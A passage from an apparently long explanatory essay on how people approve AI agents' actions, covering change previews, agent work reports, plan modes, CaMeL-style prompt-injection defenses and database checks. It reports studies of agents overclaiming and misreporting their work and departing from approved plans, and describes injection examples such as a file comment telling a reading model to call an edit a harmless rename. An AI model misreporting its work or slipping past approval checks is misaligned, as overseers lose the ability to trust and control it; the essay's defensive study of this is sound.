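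The structured summary is accurate but shows only the fields its designer chose. The tests pass because none of them checks for access to another customer's account. A clean result can mislead a reviewer, as some simulations and database rehearsals did. The designer could add a warning for changes to login code, but would also have to think of payments, encryption and everything else that matters. For a rename, software can do better by performing the rename itself on the original files and comparing the result with the agent's, which here would differ in exactly one line.

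The second model misread that line. It could also have left out a change or described one that wasn't there. The agent may have described its plan honestly, but it wrote that statement before it made the mistake. An attacker can influence both texts, for example by using a comment in one of the files to instruct any model reading it to call the change a harmless rename, but the comment wouldn't affect the line counts.

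### Pull-request descriptions and the code

A pull request proposes changes to a project, and the changes take effect when somebody merges the request. Agents often write the request's description, and researchers can compare this model-written preview with the code.

In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) used a formula to score how well the descriptions of 23,247 pull requests from five agents matched the code changes. The formula is based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions were changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were badly mismatched. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

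Two of the researchers also labelled 600 pull requests by hand. About 74% of the pull requests the formula flagged were real mismatches, but it found only 55% of all the real mismatches. It would probably pass the rename description above, because it doesn't examine what the code does.

The researchers then classified 432 full or partial mismatches by hand. In 45.4% the description claimed changes that the code didn't contain, and in 22.0% it left out significant changes. The omissions are probably harder to catch, because an approver who checks the code for each change in the description will notice if one is missing but can miss changes that the description never mentions.

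Projects accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Reviewers may have noticed the mismatches, but unfinished work could also explain part of the difference, since 18.8% of the classified descriptions were placeholders or incomplete.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Agents averaged 0.94 and people 0.93 on one measure of how close a description is in meaning to its diff. But a high score mainly means that the two texts concern the same things, and changing `and` to `or` would hardly affect it. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents described individual commits, the saved steps within a pull request, better than people did, but that people were better at summarizing the whole request, which is usually what a reviewer reads first.

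### What agents report about their own work

Checking reports claim by claim gives a much higher rate of error. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the judgements. A claim was unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it asserted more than they established. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 contained two or more.

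Much of the gap between 1.7% and 37% probably comes from differences in method. Here, a report is counted if it contains even one bad claim, while Gong and colleagues' formula scores the description as a whole. Work reports also include claims about tests and deployments, which a diff can't confirm.

Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was meant to update hadn't changed. Another reported that production was "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of the previous version. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after users challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

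Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested whether agents that were asked to review a set of files had looked at all of them. The test was lenient, counting a file as seen if a single line unique to it had reached the model. Across 12 models and 1,140 runs, agents left at least one file unseen in 67.9% of runs. A judging model then compared the agents' reports in those runs with the list of unseen files:

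| What the report said about coverage | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had seen every file. The researchers made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so these rates don't apply to all agent work.

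Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests whether coding agents can build other agents. Its records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) also used SWE-chat and found that an agent's report mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, so that isn't necessarily a fault. More worryingly, the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the order of steps in its report resembled the plan rather than the log of what it had done. An approver who checks the report against the plan could therefore find that they match even though the work departed from the plan.

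### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raise the same problem, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer saw the data. Cryptographers use the phrase "what you see is what you sign" for the requirement that the display match the signed data.

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 shows what can happen when a preview does not match the transaction being signed. Bybit's staff were making a routine transfer from a wallet that needed several people's signatures. They used a web interface from the company Safe, and attackers had altered its code after compromising a Safe developer's computer. The page displayed the expected transfer but sent a different transaction for signing, which gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI put the loss at about $1.5 billion and attributed the theft to North Korea.

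The signers' hardware devices received the real transaction but displayed it in a form that was hard to interpret, so the only display Bybit's staff could easily read was the false one. An approval screen for an agent can also be false or hard to understand. Software that the agent can't alter should generate the screen from the exact action awaiting approval, in a form the approver can understand.

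Qin and Duan (2026), in *What I Sign Is Not What I See*, tested the second requirement. They recruited experienced users of cryptocurrency wallets and showed each of them six simulated requests. One group saw a copy of MetaMask's ordinary screen. The other also saw a plain-language sentence saying what the signature would do, highlighted details, and a risk label in green, yellow or red. These are the shares who chose to sign:

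| Request | Risk | Ordinary screen | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log in to a marketplace | Low | 61.5% | 86.3% |
| Create a digital collectible | Low | 57.7% | 92.2% |
| Vote in an online organization | Medium | 69.2% | 66.7% |
| Move or swap tokens | Medium | 73.1% | 51.0% |
| Allow unlimited spending | High | 36.5% | 9.8% |
| Sign a phishing message | High | 32.7% | 17.7% |

The explanations made people more willing to sign safe requests and less willing to sign dangerous ones. Qin and Duan report that average accuracy rose from 67.9% to 84.2%.

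The exact figures are less certain. The study reports 128 participants, 64 in each group, but the percentages in the table fit groups of 52 and 51, and several of the statistical tests imply about 103 people. The two averages can't be reproduced from the table either, whether medium-risk requests are treated as ones to sign, treated as ones to refuse, or left out. The results still favour the explanations under all three scoring methods.

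The experiment also can't separate the effect of the sentences from that of the risk labels, which participants mentioned most often in their comments. It didn't test free text from a language model either. Software produced the sentences by filling in templates with details of the request, so they were closer to the structured summary in the rename example. One participant saw the danger of relying on them: "If it ever got something wrong, that would be worse than no explanation."

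### The case for model-written text

A template can show that a signature allows a company to spend 100 dollars, but not why the user would want that. A diff has the same limit. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a change that adds a five-second timeout to a call to another service, so that the application doesn't hang when the service fails to respond. An approver who knows this purpose can ask whether five seconds is the right length, or whether the application should retry the call.

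A model can also point out what is important. Maddila and colleagues describe ARCTIC, a code-review system at Meta, part of which picks out the few places in a diff that most need a person's attention. On a test of judging whether a change needed a comment, it did 2.4 times as well as Meta's existing AI reviewer. Putting `auth/login.py` at the top of the list would help the shop more than a count of changed lines.

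*Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a literature review, cites research in which developers consistently preferred model-written descriptions of changes to human-written ones. But it reports that minor changes to the instructions can make the summaries vary considerably when the model has no examples to follow.

Readable text tends to lose detail. *NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2025) compared having a model edit code directly with having it edit through a plain-language summary. Editing through the summary was slightly less accurate, mostly because summaries had omitted or simplified details such as boundary conditions. A summary could lose the difference between `and` and `or` in a login check in the same way.

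### Linking sentences to effects

A combined display could keep the model's explanation, link each sentence to the computed effects it describes, and list the effects that no sentence covers. For the rename, it might look like this:

| Model's sentence | Computed effects |
|---|---|
| "Renames `user_id` to `account_id`" | 105 lines in 14 files, identical to an automatic rename |
| None | `auth/login.py`: `and` became `or` |

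This works only if the links are precise. If the display linked sentences to whole files, the rename would seem to account for all of `auth/login.py`, and the display would have nothing to flag. If a model chose the links, it could misread the line again and link it to the rename.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that makes the second risk visible to the reviewer by connecting an agent's claims to the files, commands and checks behind them. Ordinary software extracts the records from the session, a model groups and links them, and the reviewer can open the original record behind any link. Kim and colleagues demonstrated the system on one data analysis session and one coding session, but did not measure how often the links were wrong.

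*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) links a web agent's answer to the pages it relied on, with the agent's search terms and filters restored. A user looking for a cheap apartment can then see, for example, that the agent searched in the wrong place. On 96 tasks, the system found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered evidence. In a study with 14 people, those who completed the checking tasks correctly did so faster and with less effort when they used the system.

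NaturalEdit highlights the matching code when a developer points at part of a summary. Two experts rated 487 of these links between summary and code and gave them high marks overall. Twenty developers completed 95% of their tasks correctly with NaturalEdit and 82% with a simpler version, though that version also lacked features other than the links. The experts found that important changes stood out less as summaries of changes became more detailed. None of these three evaluations tested whether approvers would catch a harmful edit that a summary had left out.

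Other systems check the text itself. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to build a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. On 2,356 claims, it found 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. Given only a simple instruction to look for unfaithful claims, the same model found 60%. A checker's judgments also need to be checked. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a model to judge whether session logs supported 99 claims, it accepted 66 of them, while a person accepted 36.

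Checking whether a preview's claims are true can't reveal what it omits. If the model had written only "Renames `user_id` to `account_id`", that claim would have been true. To find the changed login check, software has to start from the effects and look for a sentence that covers each one. Flagging every unmentioned action would overwhelm the approver, since the typical session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study had 59 actions and a report with four claims. It is better to flag net changes and group those with the same explanation, as the table does with the 105 renamed lines.

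In ARCTIC, one model describes the diff without being given the agent's account of it. A second model compares this description with what the developer wanted, which ARCTIC infers mainly from their conversation with the agent, and scores the mismatch from 0 to 100. On 118 changes that people had also scored, the agreement between its scores and theirs was 0.907, where 1 is perfect. ARCTIC raises the score only for unrequested changes that are risky or clearly out of scope, so a helpful extra check doesn't count against the agent. The second model decides which changes those are, and if the first describes the login edit as part of the rename, the second has no mismatch to score.

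## Approving a plan and holding the agent to it

An agent that asks permission for every action constantly interrupts its user, who may never see how the actions fit together. In plan-then-execute, the agent investigates with limited rights, proposes a series of steps, and gains the right to act once somebody approves them. The approver makes a single decision about the whole task, but before most of the work has happened. The approval is of little use if the agent then departs from the plan.

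### What plan modes enforce

Several coding agents offer plan-then-execute as a plan mode. Software enforces some of the mode's limits by blocking tools, but other limits are only instructions, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow.

According to Continue's *What is Plan mode?*, the coding assistant's plan mode removes the tools for editing files and running terminal commands, so the model can't use them however it interprets its instructions. But every MCP tool remains available, including any that delete things. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a similar restriction to read-only operations for an agent that can normally also run SQL that changes data.

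Claude Code can still run shell commands while it plans, so those commands need to be checked. Where auto mode is available, a second model normally reviews them, and Claude Code blocks the ones it rejects. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only list. According to Anthropic, neither check applies in the sessions mentioned earlier, which allow the user to bypass permissions and don't block edits. In those sessions, little besides the model's instructions keeps it from making changes while it plans.

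The user can edit the plan before accepting it. Accepting it switches the session to another permission mode, which can be auto mode or one where the user reviews each edit. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, an agent in auto mode passes that mode on to any subagents it starts. Approval changes which actions need permission, but it doesn't turn the plan into a list of permitted actions. In auto mode, the agent can take a step that the plan never mentioned if the reviewing model accepts it.

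### Three ways to write a plan

Suppose a shop asks an agent to refund customers who bought a recalled kettle. The agent has to get the batch number from the supplier's recall notice, find the orders filled from that batch, and refund them. It can't know which refunds to make until it has found the orders.

A plan written in prose might be "Find the orders from the recalled batch and refund those customers." The approver can check that this is what the shop wants, and may notice that it leaves something out, such as a warning to customers to stop using the kettle. But they can't tell how many refunds there will be, or whether a customer who has already returned the kettle will be paid twice. Ordinary software can't compare the agent's later actions with a sentence like this, so a person or another model would have to do it.

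A list of exact calls leaves much less open:

```
refund(order=1041, amount=80.00)
refund(order=1057, amount=80.00)
... 35 more
```

The approver can see that the agent would make 37 refunds totaling $2,960, and software can hold the agent to the list. But the agent has to read the notice and the orders before it writes the list, so misleading text in the notice could have influenced the list, and the list may be out of date by the time somebody approves it.

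The agent can write a program before it reads anything:

```
notice = read_notice(12)
batch  = extract("recalled batch number", notice)
for order in find_orders(batch=batch, returned=False):
    if order.paid <= 100:
        refund(order.id, order.paid)
    else:
        ask_staff(order.id)
```

An approver who can read code knows every kind of action the agent might take. They can see that it skips returned kettles and refers refunds above $100 to staff, but not how many refunds it will make. If the notice covers a batch of 4,000 kettles at $80 each, the same program will pay out $320,000.

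Software can check every branch of a program for some properties. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company where nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without approval from the incident-response team. Their system converts the agent's program into a finite set of states and searches for any path that reaches the disconnection without the approval. If it finds one, it describes that path to the agent, which revises the program before any tool runs. Since the number of times a loop will repeat is unknown at this stage, the system allows for any number and sometimes rejects a safe plan. It leaves rules about actual values, such as the amount of a refund, to checks during execution.

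### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Writing the plan first also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) describe an assistant whose user asks it to email today's schedule to their boss. The assistant commits to reading the calendar and then sending one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add a second email or change the recipient, though it can change what the email says.

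The protection is weaker if the plan fixes only which tools the agent may use. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent limited to finding and moving files could still be tricked into moving sensitive ones to a public drive.

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, also controls the data that pass between steps. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder:

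1. One model sees only the request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the address.
3. An interpreter runs the program and records that the address came from an email, which anyone could have written.
4. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter applies a policy. It can send to a known address immediately, but asks the user about an unknown one.

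In the kettle program, the second model would perform the `extract` step. A forged notice couldn't make the agent delete orders or email the customer list, because the program contains no such calls. But it could supply the wrong batch number, and the program would refund the wrong customers. A policy requiring staff to confirm any batch number taken from a notice would prevent this.

Planted text can also affect which branch of a program runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this branch steering. The attacker can choose among the branches already in the plan but can't add a new one.

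The drawback of this protection is that the agent can't respond to surprises. If the notice says that the supplier will pay the refunds itself, an ordinary agent might stop and tell the shop, but the program will go on refunding. Someone also has to write and maintain the policies, and answer the questions they raise. Under its strict policy, CaMeL completed 67% of tasks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel and banking work. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted data as equally risky.

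A planner can prepare for more surprises by writing more branches. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which adapts the method to agents that operate a desktop, the plans averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches. They averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for plans on AgentDojo. Few approvers would read 213 lines, and each extra branch is another an attacker could select. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) compared this system with COBRA, which merges several plans instead of committing to one. On 86 matched tasks, the single-plan system completed 22 and COBRA 36.

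The shop could make the plan both safe and informative by approving the program, letting it find the orders, and having it pause before the first refund to show the 37 calls it is about to make. The approver would then see the exact refunds, and the notice could have influenced those refunds only through the batch number.

### Whether people notice a flawed plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work through six everyday tasks with an agent based on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The agent's original plans were correct for three tasks and flawed for the other three. The researchers divided participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plans and whether they could correct the agent's actions as it worked. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce the right result.

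The 127 people who couldn't edit the plans give the clearest evidence, because they all judged the same ones. The last column of this table covers the 63 of them who couldn't correct the agent's actions either:

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Correct results without intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency transactions | Flawed | 84% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 84% | 78% |
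| Television repair booking | Flawed | 94% | 44% |
| Alarm | Correct | 95% | 95% |
| Flights | Correct | 86% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 87% of the flawed plans and 87% of the correct ones, so their approval gave no information about whether a plan was right. Trusting the credit card plan was often reasonable because the agent usually got the right result anyway, but the currency plan failed every time.

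That plan looked complete because it mentioned both transactions, but it put them in one step. The agent took only one action per step, so it skipped a transaction. The tutorial had explained this rule, but participants had to remember it to see the problem. Real approvers have a similar problem when they don't know how an agent will turn a sentence into tool calls. He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step.

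The trip to Japan had the opposite problem. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, so even someone who judged the plan perfectly would not have predicted the result.

Editing raised the currency plan's success rate from 0% to between 10% and 13%. But it lowered the average quality of the correct plans from 5 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8, and success on the alarm task fell from 89–95% to 75–82%. Letting people correct individual actions was more useful for the trip, where success rose from 3–6% to 22–23%. Taking part in either stage also made people less confident about that stage.

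The participants were crowdworkers whose only stake was a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. Current models would make fewer mistakes of this kind, but that doesn't necessarily make approvers more reliable, since people who rarely see a flawed plan may check less carefully.

Checking an agent's work as it happens is also difficult. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes an early study in which the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. Some participants overlooked an early mistake because the agent kept going and they expected it to correct itself. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate various failures and found that failures rated as more severe were also rated as harder to notice. The users were giving opinions about described scenarios,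 so the study did not test which failures people catch.

### Whether agents follow their plans

Mittal and colleagues also used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 complaints about agents' conduct, such as going beyond what the user requested or taking consequential actions without approval. People post about experiences that annoy them, so the count doesn't measure how often agents behave this way.

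*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents follow their own plans. The researchers had three language models write plans, then gave each plan back to the same model as text while it worked one step at a time. Software checked whether the model completed the planned steps in order. On three benchmarks, 12% to 45% of runs did so, depending on the model and benchmark. On the fourth, which consists of web tasks, 42% to 68% did.

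Agents followed longer plans less often. On the Mind2Web benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 kept to 39% of plans with four or five steps but only 10% of those with eight to ten. Departing from a plan may be sensible, for example if a step turns out to be unnecessary. But the checking software ignored any extra actions between the planned steps, so a run that passed could include an action the approver would have rejected.

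Oota and colleagues then used programs that enforce a plan's structure. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld, the household game described earlier, and from 36% to 44% on software tasks. The most successful program in ALFWorld tried several plans and kept the best result, which a shop can't do with refunds. The higher success rates therefore don't show that agents do better when held to one approved plan.

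### Storing the approved call

The surest way to prevent an action from changing after approval is to keep the model out of the step that carries it out. Before requesting approval, software stores the exact call, including the tool, its arguments, the target system and the account. After approval, it sends the stored call instead of having the model generate it again. Terraform's saved plans and the program that applies changes in PostgresAI's design both work this way. The software can also use the stored call to fill in the approval screen.

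Developers who use Claude Code's toolkit could add such a check themselves. According to Anthropic, they can supply a function that decides whether to allow a tool call, and this function could compare each call with the approved list. However, it only receives calls that no earlier rule has settled, so if a general rule already allows `refund`, the function won't receive any refund calls to check.

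If the agent edits `setup.py` after somebody approves `python3 setup.py`, the approved command will run code that nobody approved. The software can detect this by storing a hash of the script with the command and checking it before the command runs.

It also has to make sure one approval leads to one action. If the connection fails after it sends a refund request, the payment company may or may not have received the request, and sending it again could pay the customer twice. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, an identifier that lets them recognize a repeated request and carry it out only once.

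### Refusing to act on old information

Storing the call doesn't prevent state drift. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that take at least two tool calls and found that 56 could go wrong if something changed between a check and the action that relied on it. They combined vulnerable pairs of calls into single tools, which cut the average gap between the two calls from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. That leaves an attacker much less time, but it can't help when a person takes an hour between the two calls to approve the action.

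A version check works however long the approver takes. HTTP has one built in. When an agent reads a customer's record, the server can include a tag that identifies the current version, such as `"v7"`. The agent sends the tag back with its change:

```
PATCH /customers/58
If-Match: "v7"

{"credit_limit": 500}
```

If somebody has edited the record since, its tag will be different, and the server will refuse the change with the error "412 Precondition Failed". The server has to compare the tag and make the change as one operation, or another edit could happen in between. Some services ignore `If-Match` and apply the change anyway, so developers need to test for this with an outdated tag.

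The tag covers only one record. If the new credit limit was based on the customer's unpaid invoices, a new invoice may not change the tag on the customer record. The problem is even harder on web pages, where an ordinary button has no version check. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a page can change between a browser agent's plan and its click. The agent can read the price and recipient again just before it clicks, but the page could still change between that check and the click.

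### A refund with two checks

Suppose the shop makes refunds by marking orders in its own database, and another program later pays the marked amounts. The database also stores the recall notice and raises its version number whenever the supplier changes it. In the preview, the notice was at version 7 and 37 orders matched. The approver accepts any result from 30 to 37 orders, to allow for customers who return their kettles in the meantime. The stored action is:

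```
BEGIN;

SELECT version FROM notices WHERE id = 12 FOR SHARE;
-- continue only if the version is 7

UPDATE orders SET refund_due = paid
WHERE batch = 'K-118' AND NOT returned AND refund_due IS NULL;
-- continue only if this changed 30 to 37 rows

COMMIT;
```

An ordinary program runs these statements and rolls back if either check fails. `FOR SHARE` stops anyone from changing the notice until the transaction ends. The row-count bound is a post-condition, like the minimum balances in the cryptocurrency examples. These are some events that could follow the approval:

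| Event | Notice version | Orders changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier adds another batch to the notice | 8 | None | Stops at the version check |
| Two customers return their kettles | 7 | 35 | Commits, correctly leaving them out |
| The shop sells three more kettles from the batch | 7 | 40 | Rolls back |
| One customer returns a kettle and another buys one | 7 | 37 | Commits, with one refund nobody approved |
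| The program loses the reply to a successful commit and tries again | 7 | 0 | Rolls back, so nobody is paid twice |

The extra refund in the fourth case is probably right, but a row count can't detect that one order has replaced another. Storing the 37 order numbers would catch it.

Checking the count also doesn't catch changes in the amounts. Suppose a trigger in production adds delivery costs to each refund, and the test copy used for the preview doesn't have that trigger. The number of orders would still be 37, but a limit of $2,960 on the total would stop the commit. If the trigger instead cancelled the customers' loyalty points, both checks would pass.

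The devices address different sources of error:

| Device | Source of error | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the stored call | Changed action: removed | The same call may have different effects |
| Checking the notice's version | State drift: removed for the notice | Orders can still change |
| Limiting the row count | State drift and a wrong model of the system: caught if they push the count out of range | Wrong orders or amounts in the right number of rows |
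| Building the approval screen from the stored call | Misleading display: reduced | The approver may misread it or not read it |

Even with these devices, effects that nobody recorded remain the source of error. To control loyalty points, for example, the shop would have to include them in the preview and then set a limit on them too.

### When to ask again

If a check fails or the agent proposes a change to the plan, the software should make a new preview and ask for approval again. The preview is easier to judge if it shows only what has changed, such as "three orders added, $240 more", because the approver doesn't have to compare two lists of about 40 refunds.

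A new preview also has to account for work already done. If the agent was making the refunds one at a time and stopped after 20, the new plan should contain only the remaining 17.

Agents depart from their plans so often that asking for approval each time would bring back the constant interruptions. The shop could let the agent add reads of its own data without asking, but require approval for any write outside the plan. It could also forbid some writes entirely. One contributor to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How should coding agents enforce approval boundaries*, recommends using fixed rules to block whole classes of action, such as deleting or sending, before anything reaches an approver. The same contributor warns against relying on an agent's estimate of how much an action will affect, because that estimate comes from the system under review.

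The approver can also agree to a range in advance. If they had accepted up to 45 refunds of at most $80 each for orders from batch K-118, the three extra sales would not have required another decision. But the approver would have risked up to $3,600 instead of $2,960, and given up the chance to look at those three orders before the agent refunded them.
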